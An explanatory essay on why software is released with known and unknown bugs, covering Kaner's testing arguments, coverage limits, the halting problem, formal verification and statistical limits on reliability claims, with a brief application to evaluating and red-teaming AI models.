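# Why software ships with bugs, and what this means for testing AI systems before release

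## Bugs, tests and the decision to release

Nearly every program people use contains bugs. A bug, also called a fault or defect, is a mistake in a program or its design that can make the program behave wrongly. Companies test their software before releasing it, which removes many bugs but not all of them. At release, the makers know about some of the remaining bugs and have chosen to leave them in, while nobody has found the others. Software engineers have argued about both kinds since the 1960s, and the argument now extends to AI models, which companies also test and then release with faults.

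At a NATO conference on software engineering near Rome in October 1969, a participant named Hopkins said that programmers use the word "bugs" to preserve their sanity, because they could not bear to have made that many "mistakes". *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the conference report, also gives his figure of about 1000 errors in each release of OS/360, the operating system of IBM's large computers. The number changed little from one release to the next, but Hopkins did not know how it related to the real number of errors in the system.

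### One field, from specification to release

Suppose an online shop sells 1 to 1000 units at a time and wants a box on its order form for the quantity. The specification, a statement of what the system should do, might be that the box accepts any whole number from 1 to 1000 and shows an error message for anything else. When a programmer writes the code, she mistakenly types "less than 1000" instead of "less than or equal to 1000".

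A failure is an occasion on which the running system behaves wrongly. A bug that makes a shop's software reject orders of exactly 1000 units causes no failure until somebody places such an order. It causes fifty failures if fifty wholesalers each place one, and none if every customer wants three units.

Testers try to make software fail before a customer does. They write test cases, each consisting of an input and a way to judge the result. In his 1997 magazine column *The Impossibility of Complete Testing*, Cem Kaner explains this work to non-programmers using a field that accepts whole numbers from 1 to 1000. He says testers could try all 1000 valid values, but that would take a long time, so they normally try values at the edges, such as 0, 1, 1000 and 1001. This works well for finding mistakes at the limits of the range. It works less well when the code handles some middle range of numbers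 by a different method, because the edge values can pass while an untested value fails.

A test oracle is whatever tells the tester whether an output is right. Here the oracle is the specification, which makes clear whether the field should accept 1000. It doesn't cover "007", "12.0", or a 5 with a space in front of it, so for those the tester has to ask somebody or use her own judgment. A clear oracle can also narrow the tester's attention. Kaner (2006), in *Updating some core concepts in software testing*, describes testers who concentrated so hard on verifying the expected result that they overlooked a different failure in front of them. For example, the field might correctly accept 1000 but also wipe the delivery address.

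Coverage is the share of some countable set that the tests have exercised. The set can be lines of code, branches, paths through the program or situations of use, and the coverage figure depends heavily on which is chosen. Suppose the check on the quantity consists of two lines, one that accepts and one that rejects. Testing it with 1 and 0 runs both lines, so line coverage is 100 percent, but neither test finds the bug at 1000. The same two tests cover only one of the thousand valid inputs.

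The operational profile is the set of frequencies with which different inputs and situations occur in real use. In this shop, most inputs are probably ones and twos, so a tester who concentrates on edge cases spends her day on inputs that customers rarely type. She has reasons to do this. In *Fundamental Challenges in Software Testing*, Kaner (2003) lists both a test's power and its resemblance to what users will actually meet among the qualities of a good test, and adds that no test has every quality on his list.

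The test with 1000 fails, and the tester files a bug report in the tracker, the project's shared database of known problems. A useful report gives the version of the program, the steps that produce the failure, what happened and what should have happened. It usually also gives a severity, meaning how much harm the bug does when it causes a failure. Severity doesn't depend on how often the failure happens, so a bug that turns away the shop's largest orders twice a year is more severe than a spelling mistake in the error message that hundreds of people see every day.

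The team then triages the known bugs, deciding which to fix before release and which to leave in. The bug at 1000 is an easy case. The programmer corrects the comparison, and the tester reruns the test and closes the report. A few days before release, she types 999999999999999 into the shop's form, and the page freezes. Kaner mentions this input because some programs fail on it due to its length in characters, not its value.

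The team must now decide whether to fix the bug before release. A fix can introduce new problems, and a late fix leaves little time to find them. Needham, another participant at the Rome conference, warned that when the person making a fix does not understand much of the system, the fix may be "locally right but globally wrong". Leaving a bug in also costs money when customers call for help. Kaner put the average cost of a technical support call in the 1990s at about $23, so a publisher that prevented some 43,500 calls saved $1 million. But hardly anyone will order a quadrillion units, and anyone who does can reload the page. The team therefore releases the form with the bug and keeps the report open for the next version.

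A product can ship only if it meets its release criterion, a condition set in advance. An online shop's criterion might be that no open bug loses a customer's data, and a page that freezes on an empty form does not break that rule. Such a criterion is only as reliable as the severity labels it depends on. Kaner's 2003 lecture lists "process myths", things that companies believe about themselves. One is that they fix every bug of a given severity and never lower a bug's severity to avoid fixing it.

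### The two ways a bug ships

Everyone on the team knew about the frozen page, but the same release may also contain a bug that none of them has heard of. Kaner imagines a user who types a digit and backspaces over it hundreds of times, until the keystrokes overflow the memory that the program reserves for input. He writes that programs with such a bug have existed. If nobody on the team tried this, the bug is not in the tracker, and a release criterion about open bugs could not have kept it out of the release.

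Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made a famous remark about such unknown bugs at the Rome conference of October 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Buxton and Randell print it directly after a claim by Perlis, another participant, that a number of properly studied test cases "will exhaust the testing problem". It reads like a retort, but the editors assembled the discussion from transcripts and papers, so the order may be theirs. A fuller wording, that testing can never show that bugs are absent, appears in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), the second edition of notes he had dated August 1969. He reaches that conclusion there by arguing that a multiplying circuit would need more than 10,000 years to work through every pair of numbers it accepts.

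A failed test with 1000 in the quantity field proves that the program has a bug, whereas a passed test with 500 proves only that the field handled 500. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies Dijkstra's "never" by pointing out that one can try every input when a function has a small, finite set of them, as Dijkstra knew. A tester could try all 1000 valid quantities, but not every invalid one or every sequence of keystrokes. Dijkstra's remark is therefore about right for the form that customers use, though too strong for a very simple function.

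The Rome report contains a good example of a bug that tests had missed. Lucas, who presented the work of IBM's laboratory in Vienna, described an error in how a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the machine) for the language PL/I allotted memory. Neither the compiler's writers nor IBM's product test had found it, and Lucas doubted that random tests would easily have done so. His colleagues found it when they tried to prove mathematically that the mechanism was correct. When someone asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, Lucas answered that nobody knows, which was his point. Reynolds added that an obscure bug becomes more likely to appear as time passes and more people use the program. In effect, customers test a program much more extensively after release than anyone did before it.

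Kaner is the best source from the period on bugs that companies ship knowingly. He wrote in 1997 that every software company he had ever worked for or advised had deliberately released software with known bugs. He had described the practice in print since 1988, and nobody had contacted him to call the description unrealistic. This is one man's experience and not a survey, but the experience is broad. The client list for his consulting firm, given in *About Me*, includes Microsoft, Intel, Oracle and Hewlett-Packard. In 2006 he called deferring a bug neither uncommon nor unethical, but he expected testers to research it well enough for the team to understand what might happen if it shipped. He was more critical in another article, complaining that publishers "routinely ship products with known defects, sometimes very serious defects."

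### Why Kaner had to explain this to lawyers

Kaner had supervised testing at the publisher of WordStar, a popular word processor, in the early 1980s, and earned a law degree in 1994. From 1996 to mid-2000 he spent about a third of his working time, unpaid, on proposed legislation about software and electronic commerce. The proposal that worried him most was Article 2B, an addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial dealings. All the American states have adopted most of the Code (Kaner, 1997). The 340-page draft of Article 2B would have governed every contract to develop, sell, license or support software. In the summer of 1997 the 300 commissioners of the body that drafts such laws, senior lawyers who serve as volunteers, met in Sacramento to review it. Kaner attended as a critic because he thought the draft would make publishers less accountable to their customers.

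Kaner did not believe that anyone could make products without defects, so he could not argue that the law should demand them. He admitted that this complicated his position, and he spent much of his time at these meetings teaching basic lessons about software. The main one was that nobody can fully test a program, because there are far too many possible inputs, combinations of inputs and paths through the code. Lawyers were not the only ones who needed this lesson. People were still signing contracts that promised a fully tested program, and executives were still telling testers that they were responsible for finding all the bugs.

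Kaner's alternative distinguishes bugs a company missed from bugs it knowingly shipped. He would not penalise a company that developed and tested with reasonable care but still missed a bug. If the company knew of the bug, calculated that shipping was cheaper than fixing it, and didn't tell the customer, he saw no reason for the customer to pay for the lost data. Hindsight makes the first case look like the second. In *Software Negligence and Testing Coverage*, Kaner (1996) observes that after an accident it will almost always look cheaper to have fixed the bug, because by then everyone knows what the bug is. Before the accident, the company would also have had to pay to find it.

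A rule that depends on what a company knew about its bugs has an obvious weakness, because it rewards the company for not looking for them. Kaner answered that publishers who do virtually no testing deserve no protection either. A court then has to decide how much testing is reasonable, which is harder than deciding whether a bug report was in the tracker.

Article 2B later became a separate proposal, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which by Kaner's account only Virginia and Maryland adopted. His distinction had more success. *Contract Law in Context* (Hillman, 2010) records that the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers whose publications guide judges without binding them, approved its Principles of the Law of Software Contracts in May 2009. Hillman had been the project's Reporter. Under the draft that Kaner described in 2007, a vendor is liable for the damage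 caused by a hidden defect if it knew of the defect, sold the product without disclosing it, and the defect was serious enough to count as a significant breach of the contract. Kaner helped write the Principles, so he is hardly a neutral judge of them. By his account, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation sent a letter before the vote asking for more time to review the draft and calling the disclosure duty very new and onerous.

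### AI models, evaluations and red teaming

The AI model behind a chatbot is also software, but nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Developers write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well against a huge body of examples and feedback. These numbers determine how the model behaves. If such a model took the shop's orders and refused one for 1000 units, no programmer could open a file and find the wrong comparison sign. The nearest thing to a specification is usually a prose document about how the model should behave, and the model can give different answers to the same request. Developers therefore rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a set of tasks or questions, and a person or a program scores the answers. The result is often a rate, such as 3 bad answers in 1000,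 rather than the pass or fail of the order form test. A model's capabilities can differ from its tendencies. For example, it may be able to write code that breaks into a server but rarely do so when a stranger asks. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make the system behave badly. The red team can report such an input much as the shop's tester reported the bug, but the repair often consists of more training, which can change the model's answers to questions that nobody had complained about.

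## Why a program cannot be tested completely

Kaner's argument to the lawyers depends on counting tests. His 1997 column calculates how many it would take to cover every input, every combination of inputs and every path, mostly for examples far smaller than any commercial program.

### Inputs and combinations of inputs

A tester who tries only the edges of a range assumes that the values in between behave alike. Kaner's counterexample is a program that computes chi-square, a statistical function that takes a number called the degrees of freedom. The program uses one formula when that number is 1, another for larger values, and a third, faster one from 100 up, but a tester who hasn't read the code has no reason to try 100.

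Invalid inputs far outnumber valid ones. If the shop's quantity field holds up to 20 characters and the keyboard offers 95, customers can type about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different texts into it. They can also enter the same text with different keystrokes, like Kaner's user who keeps backspacing.

Timing adds further cases. Kaner imagines someone who types 123, waits a minute and then types 4567. On a telephone, the system would time out during the pause and discard the second group of digits. A tester might also try several short pauses that together exceed the limit, or a digit that arrives just as the time runs out. A pause can have any length, so she can never test them all.

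If a program has V variables, and the first can take N₁ values, the second N₂ and so on, the number of combinations is N₁ × N₂ × … × N_V. Kaner's example is a program that adds a number from 1 to 100 to a number from 1 to 25, which has 100 × 25 = 2500 valid pairs of inputs. If the shop's order form has 1000 quantities, 200 countries, 4 delivery methods, 5 ways to pay and a checkbox for gift wrapping, there are 1000 × 200 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 8 million combinations. Testing them nonstop at one minute each would take about 15 years. The true number is lower if some choices exclude others, for example if the shop doesn't offer express delivery everywhere, but it would still be far too high to test by hand.

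The equipment around a program also varies. Kaner recalls programs that could print and display at high resolution, but crashed when a user with both settings asked for a print preview. In his 2003 lecture, he adds that complete testing would have to include every configuration of servers that the company doesn't control.

Richard Bender, a testing specialist, sold a program called SoftTest that estimated from a specification how many different tests were possible. Kaner was in Bender's office when SoftTest analysed a complex program and estimated 10¹⁰⁰ possible tests. It then suggested a set of about 3000. Testers can choose such a set sensibly, for example by covering every pair of settings. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), covering every pair could have detected 97 percent of the flaws behind 109 recalls of software-controlled devices. But even a well-chosen set leaves most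 of the possible tests unrun.

As with Dijkstra's multiplying circuit, even a function with two inputs can have too many possible inputs to test them all. One example is a function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers, a standard size on modern processors. Each number can have 2⁶⁴ values, so there are 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that ran and checked a billion additions per second would need about 10²² years. A million such computers would still need about 10¹⁶ years, hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

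### Paths through the code

A path is the whole series of steps a program takes from start to exit. Kaner borrows his main example from Glenford Myers's 1979 book *The Art of Software Testing*. The program starts at point A and runs to point X, where it either exits or returns to A. It can reach X at most 20 times. Five routes lead from A to X. One goes through B, and the other four go through C, after which the route splits in two and each branch splits in two again.

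If the program passes X once, it can have taken any of the 5 routes. If it passes X twice, it can have taken any of the 5 routes each time, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 paths. Twenty passes allow 5²⁰ paths, or about 95 trillion. The total is

5 + 5² + 5³ + … + 5²⁰ = (5²¹ − 5) / 4 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴.

Completely testing a program with only one loop and five decision points would take about 100 trillion tests, according to Kaner. Someone who could write, run and check one test every five minutes would finish in about a billion years. Kaner expects that students in their first programming course write more complex programs than this.

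The billion-year figure assumes that each test takes five minutes. A computer that ran a million tests per second would finish in under four years, and a thousand such computers would need about a day and a half. But if the program could pass X 30 times instead of 20, there would be about 1.2 × 10²¹ paths, and one such computer would need 37 million years. Each extra pass multiplies the work by five, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about four more passes in the same time. The calculation also treats the decisions as independent. In a real program, an early decision often determines a later one, so some of the counted paths can never occur.

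Some testers answer that they don't need to test whole paths. For Myers's program, they would run each of the five routes once and add one test that goes round the loop 20 times, because they think a route that works the first time is unlikely to fail later. Kaner replies that they are sometimes wrong, because the second trip may start with different data left by earlier steps. Kaner's *An Overview of High Volume Automated Testing* gives an example from WordStar. Each time a user made text bold and then italic, the program failed to release a little memory, and after enough repetitions it crashed. Making the text italic first and then bold didn't cause this problem.

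There is some evidence that such bugs are common enough to matter. *High Volume Test Automation* (Kaner, Bond and McGee, 2004) describes a manufacturer of mass-market devices, which it calls "Mentsville". The company's testers took tests that the software had already passed individually and ran them in long random sequences until something failed. These runs added nothing to the usual coverage figures, but in one release they produced 293 reported failures from 74 different bugs, including 14 "showstoppers". The company insisted on anonymity, so outsiders can't check the numbers, though Kaner, Bond and McGee had access to its records.

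### Full coverage is not complete testing

Since nobody can run every possible test, companies choose a smaller, reachable target. A popular one is to run every line of code, or every branch, meaning every outcome of every decision, and to measure progress with a tool called a coverage monitor. Kaner complains that some people in the 1990s claimed that 100 percent coverage was complete testing.

The following payroll program is adapted from an example that Kaner credits to Bender:

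```
pay = 1000000
if worked_this_week:
    pay = hours * rate
if on_vacation:
    pay = vacation_pay
print_paycheck(pay)
```

The first line contains a bug, because pay should start at 0. A tester runs the program for one employee who worked all week and another who spent the week on vacation. Both paychecks are correct. The two tests run every line, and each "if" comes out true once and false once, so line and branch coverage are 100 percent. When an employee takes a week of unpaid leave, both conditions are false, nothing replaces the starting value, and the program prints a paycheck for $1,000,000.

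A stricter measure would have caught this bug. The program has four paths, and a tester who had to cover all of them would have run the one where both conditions are false. She could also have tracked the data, checking that every value the program gives to "pay" reaches the printer in at least one test. But consider a program with a single line:

```
average = total / count
```

Consider a program that divides a total by a count. One test with a total of 10 and a count of 2 covers every line, branch and path, and the answer is correct, but the program crashes when the count is 0. The bug is a missing check, which a coverage monitor can't detect because it only tracks existing code. Kaner and colleagues report that missing code also caused crashes in a telephone system Kaner had worked on, even though the team had tested every line and branch.

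Adding the check may not be enough. Many systems let an urgent signal, or interrupt, suspend one piece of code while another runs. If the interrupt arrives just after the check and the other code sets the count to 0, the division still crashes. An interrupt could arrive after almost any line, and ordinary coverage monitors don't track those possibilities.

Code can also do what its programmer intended and still be wrong. Kaner imagines a government that changes its tax rate on May 5, 1997. A programmer who has never read the law applies the new rate to the whole year. Tests can run every line of his program without revealing that income from January to April needs a different formula.

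A coverage figure depends on what one counts, and Kaner's 1996 paper on negligence lists 101 possibilities, including lines of code and the printers and printer drivers with which a program might have to work. Kaner asks how a company should spend an extra $50,000 on testing. If it spends the money on reaching the last untested lines, it can't spend it on testing printers, and printer problems might matter more to customers who mostly want beautiful documents.

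Kaner's later paper, *Inefficiency and Ineffectiveness of Software Testing*, compares running every line to guards asking everyone at a border for identification. The guards will catch some people, but they haven't searched the ship. Kaner does think the percentage of lines run is useful when it is low, because a team then knows it is far from finished, since whole parts of the program have never run. A high percentage is much less informative, especially if managers have demanded one, because testers can meet the target with many weak tests.

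### What the halting problem adds

This counting assumes that testers run a program on one input after another. Mathematicians have proved that an alternative, a checking program that reads other programs and reports whether they have bugs, cannot work for every program.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing. According to the computer scientist Stephen Cook, Turing's 1937 paper convincingly defined what an algorithm can compute, which made it possible to prove that algorithms can't solve certain problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

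Suppose a program H could always decide correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input. D first uses H to check whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong in either case, so a program that is always right about halting can't exist. Problems like this, which no algorithm can solve for all inputs, are called undecidable.

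In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no program can determine in every case whether a payroll program prints the right paycheck for every employee. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which is easy to check. Suppose we add a first step to a correct payroll program that runs some unrelated program Q and ignores its result. If Q stops, the program prints the right paychecks. If Q never stops, it prints none. A perfect checker of payroll programs could therefore be used to find out whether Q stops, which would solve the halting problem.

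People can still prove particular programs correct. For example, anyone can see that a program which prints the number 5 and exits will stop. A checker can be useful even if it sometimes gives up, raises false alarms or asks a person for help. The theorem only rules out a checker that never needs to do any of these.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run a program on a given input until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state, which would mean it was looping. But one kilobyte of memory has 8192 bits and therefore 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number more than 2400 digits long. For a company that wants to release a program this year, the number of possible states is a more direct obstacle than undecidability.

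### Functions small enough to test completely

Some functions have few enough inputs to test them all, and faster computers have raised that limit. *Meaning of Exhaustive Software Testing* (1974), a technical report, examined a program that solved quadratic equations on a 12-bit minicomputer. A complete test needed about 64 billion cases (roughly 4000 possible values for each of the equation's three coefficients, multiplied together), which the report called infeasible. At a billion tests per second, it would take about a minute.

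Fraser and Rojas (2018), in a chapter on software testing, use a program whose only input is a 32-bit number to illustrate how many tests even a simple system allows. There are 2³² such numbers, or about 4.3 billion, but Doug Hoffman tested a 32-bit square root function on all of them, using the MasPar, a computer with many processors working in parallel (*Exhausting Your Test Options*, listed on AgileConnection under October 2003). He needed an automatic oracle to judge so many answers, so he calculated the square root in two different ways and compared the results (Kaner, Oliver and Fioravanti, *How to Actually DO High-Volume Automated Testing*).

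Two of some 4 billion results were wrong, both because of the same bug. A random sample of a million inputs would have had about a 1 in 2000 chance of catching either error. Even a random sample of a billion would have missed both more often than not.

Trying every combination of inputs can also be quick. *The Hoffman Heuristic* (Mike Kelly, 2006) describes an example. James Bach, who trains testers, gave Kelly a small time-clock program with two menus of 48 times each. Kelly tested representative values for half an hour and found a few minor problems. He had never considered trying all 2304 combinations. In about ten minutes, Bach wrote and ran a script that tried them all, and it exposed a bug at a value Kelly had skipped. But the script did not check how the page looked, and Kelly points out that it would have missed the problems he had noticed, such as part of the menus falling off the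 screen at low resolution.

Hoffman similarly concluded from the square root test that even covering all the input and result values "isn't enough to be certain" (quoted in Kelly). A function's result can depend on what is already in memory or on what other programs are doing, so the same input may give the right answer on one run and a wrong one on another. The second calculation can also be wrong, and if it has the same mistake as the first, their results agree and the test passes.

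### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification is the most serious reply to the counting argument. An engineer writes the specification in mathematical language and then proves that the code meets it for all inputs, usually with a program that checks each step of the proof.

Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. Its specification requires the result to be at least as large as both and equal to one of them. The code returns a if a is greater than b, and otherwise returns b. In the first case, the result is a, which is greater than b. In the second case, a is not greater than b, so b is at least as large as both. These two cases cover all 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers.

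For a loop, an engineer must also find a statement that is true before the loop starts, and prove that if it is true before a pass, it is still true afterwards. In Myers's program, she would have to check this for each of the five routes from A to X. The statement then holds after any number of passes, so she doesn't have to go through the 100 trillion paths. But finding a statement strong enough to be useful can be very hard.

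In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a correctness proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, the central part that controls what other programs can do. The kernel has about 8700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Ordinary use and adapting the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects before verification of the code began in earnest, and verification found another 144. This is strong evidence that proof finds bugs that use and testing miss, but the effort required explains why few companies do it. The proof also holds only if the compiler, the hardware and some code written in the processor's own instructions are correct.

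The C compiler CompCert, whose development Xavier Leroy led, has a proof of correctness for the part where compilers usually make their worst mistakes. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers by generating random C programs and comparing what the compiled versions did. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. Some were in CompCert. Its front end, which had no proof at the time, had errors that silently produced wrong code. Another bug arose because the mathematical description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert generated instructions that the processor didn't have. But the team spent about six processor-years testing CompCert without finding a program that the development version of early 2011 compiled wrongly, a better result than for any of the other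 compilers.

A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If an engineer specified only that the larger-number function must return something at least as large as both inputs, she could prove that a function is correct even if it always returns the largest number the computer can store. Kaner's tax programmer could prove that his code applies the new rate to the whole year, as he had specified, and his customers would still pay the wrong tax. The shop could easily prove that its quantity check accepts the numbers from 1 to 1000 and rejects all others. To prove the whole order page correct, it would first have to decide what the page should do with "007", and it would need a mathematical description of the browser, the network and the payment company's software.

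## What a run of tests without failures proves

Testers who cannot try every input or prove their code correct have to test a sample, and often every test passes. If the tests resemble real use, we can calculate how much a run without failures proves. When failures are rare, it proves less than most people would expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in real use, and a tester picks n inputs at random from the same population. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1 in 100 inputs will pass 10 tests about 90 percent of the time, 100 tests about 37 percent, and 300 tests about 5 percent.

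After a clean run, the tester can work backwards and ask how high the failure rate could be before this result became surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails less than once in 100 uses. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) traces the exact formula to Clopper and Pearson's 1934 work.

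The 95 percent means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have passed every test less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't quite mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing. Many people read it that way, which does little harm if they had no idea of the failure rate beforehand.

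Suppose a company sends 10,000 prompts to a chatbot and gets no harmful answers. This shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in a million, the company had a 99 percent chance of seeing this result, and a billion uses will still produce about 1,000 harmful answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need 3 million tests without a harmful answer.

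A program that meets the target may still fail the test. If the target is 1 failure in 1000 uses, the tester needs 3000 tests without a failure, but a program that fails once in 2000 uses has only a 22 percent chance of passing. Even a program that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail the test about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, a company has to make a product that fails much less often than the target allows.

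### A billion-to-one standard for aircraft

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines systems, such as flight control, that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission.

It may seem odd to give software a failure probability, since a program doesn't wear out and either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. But nobody knows when the next input that triggers a bug will arrive. Butler and Finelli therefore assumed that the program receives K inputs per hour and that each has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

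1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

A flight-control program that receives 10 inputs per second gets 360,000 in 10 hours, so p has to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that barely met this standard would average 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
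|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (about 1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours (about 11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (about 114 years) |

Testers can infer very little about the rate from a single failure, so these times are too short for a confident conclusion. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence would take 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or about 3.4 million years on one copy. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of these systems.

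Testers could save time by running the program faster than it runs in real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years, and at one input a month it falls to 16 days. Faster testing doesn't help much with aircraft, because a flight-control program receives at least about 10 inputs per second, and engineers usually design such systems to use the computer's full capacity, which leaves little room to run them faster.

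Testing is much more practical for simpler software with modest reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. Claiming fewer than one failure in a million uses with 99 percent confidence requires about 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a 32-core machine would finish at that speed in under eight minutes. The method also requires an automatic oracle and a good estimate of how often each input occurs in use. If the software runs continuously and the claim is about failures per hour, the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours of testing without a failure, which Ashmore calls barely plausible.

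### Predicting reliability from the bugs already fixed

Testers normally fix the bugs they find, so a program's failure rate early in testing doesn't apply to the version that ships. A reliability growth model is a formula that predicts future failure rates from the failures found and fixed so far. If the failure rate has been falling steadily, perhaps testers could extend the trend instead of running the long test.

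Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the six programs, A1, failed on 98 percent of its inputs at the first recorded stage and on fewer than 1 in 1000 at the sixth. They plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of bugs removed, and the points lay roughly on a straight line. Each removal cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

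If the line continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs from A1 before the predicted rate fell below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at 10 inputs per second, testers would need about 340,000 years on average to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model doesn't save testers any time, because they can't remove the last bug until it has caused a failure.

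Even this calculation is optimistic, because it extrapolates more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. Butler and Finelli also did the calculation for a slower system, with one input per minute and tests that ran a thousand times faster than real use. Finding the last bug that needed fixing in A1 would still take 42 years. Running several independently written versions and choosing the output by vote doesn't solve the problem either, because testers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together.

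Reliability growth models can be useful at lower levels of reliability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that their predictions are often accurate, and that analysts can check which model suits a particular product. But his own data show diminishing returns from testing. After 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 failures, a command and control system had an estimated average time to next failure of 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Testing for almost twelve times as long had increased the average less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

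The latest fix might also have introduced a new bug. Growth models usually assume that fixes work or that occasional bad ones average out, but one bad fix can do unlimited damage in a safety-critical system. Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the clean tests since the last fix. A tester who needs 4600 clean tests and sees a failure on the 4500th would have to start again from zero after fixing the bug.

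### How much earlier evidence can help

Also in 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's by a different method. As Littlewood summarises it, if all we know about a system is that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, we can give it only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours.

We can derive this with Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose we begin by treating all failure rates per hour, λ, as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean run we give each rate a weight proportional to that number. High rates lose most of their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the remaining weights gives

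t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system with 10,000 clean hours has about a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a 10-hour flight, which is far short of the requirement. Reducing the chance of failure to 10⁻⁹ would require a t₀ of about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure as in the first row of Butler and Finelli's table.

Before a test begins, engineers already have reasons to consider some failure rates more plausible than others. They know who wrote the program, how carefully others reviewed it and how similar systems have performed. In the simplest version of the calculation, this knowledge counts as b extra hours of running without failure, and the formula becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). Good earlier evidence can therefore shorten a test considerably. But if a company needs 10 billion hours of testing and can run only 100,000, the earlier evidence has to supply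 the other 99.999 percent. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on whatever persuaded the engineers before the test.

Littlewood doubts that knowing how a program was developed can support such a strong claim about its reliability. There is little data on how reliable programs are when companies develop them in a particular way, and such data would describe the average program rather than the one in question.

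To assess the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts combined evidence from the developers' working methods, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code. The system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. The experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, which proved sufficient when the safety of the whole plant was reassessed. The tests could not directly show whether the system met the original requirement, because they were not statistically representative of real demands. Engineers carried out statistical testing after licensing. According to Littlewood, claiming 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence requires about 46,000 demands without a failure.

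Sizewell B also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup, and Littlewood describes how a backup can support a stronger claim about the two systems together. Suppose the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has any flaw. If these are independent, the pair will fail on at most 1 demand in a million. Nobody has to test the pair directly to reach that figure, but someone still has to judge the chance that the backup is flawed. Littlewood finds independence plausible here because it concerns whether a simple device is perfect, rather than when two complicated programs fail.

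None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood notes that by 2000, the service records of recent airliners had borne out the safety claims engineers made before the aircraft entered service. But those records became available only after people had flown in the aircraft.

### The tests have to match real use

The rule of three applies only if testers draw their inputs from the operational profile, so that each situation occurs in the tests as often as it does in use. If the online shop's tester runs a thousand edge values without a failure, the result might be more reassuring than a thousand successful ordinary orders, but she can't use it to estimate the failure rate for customers.

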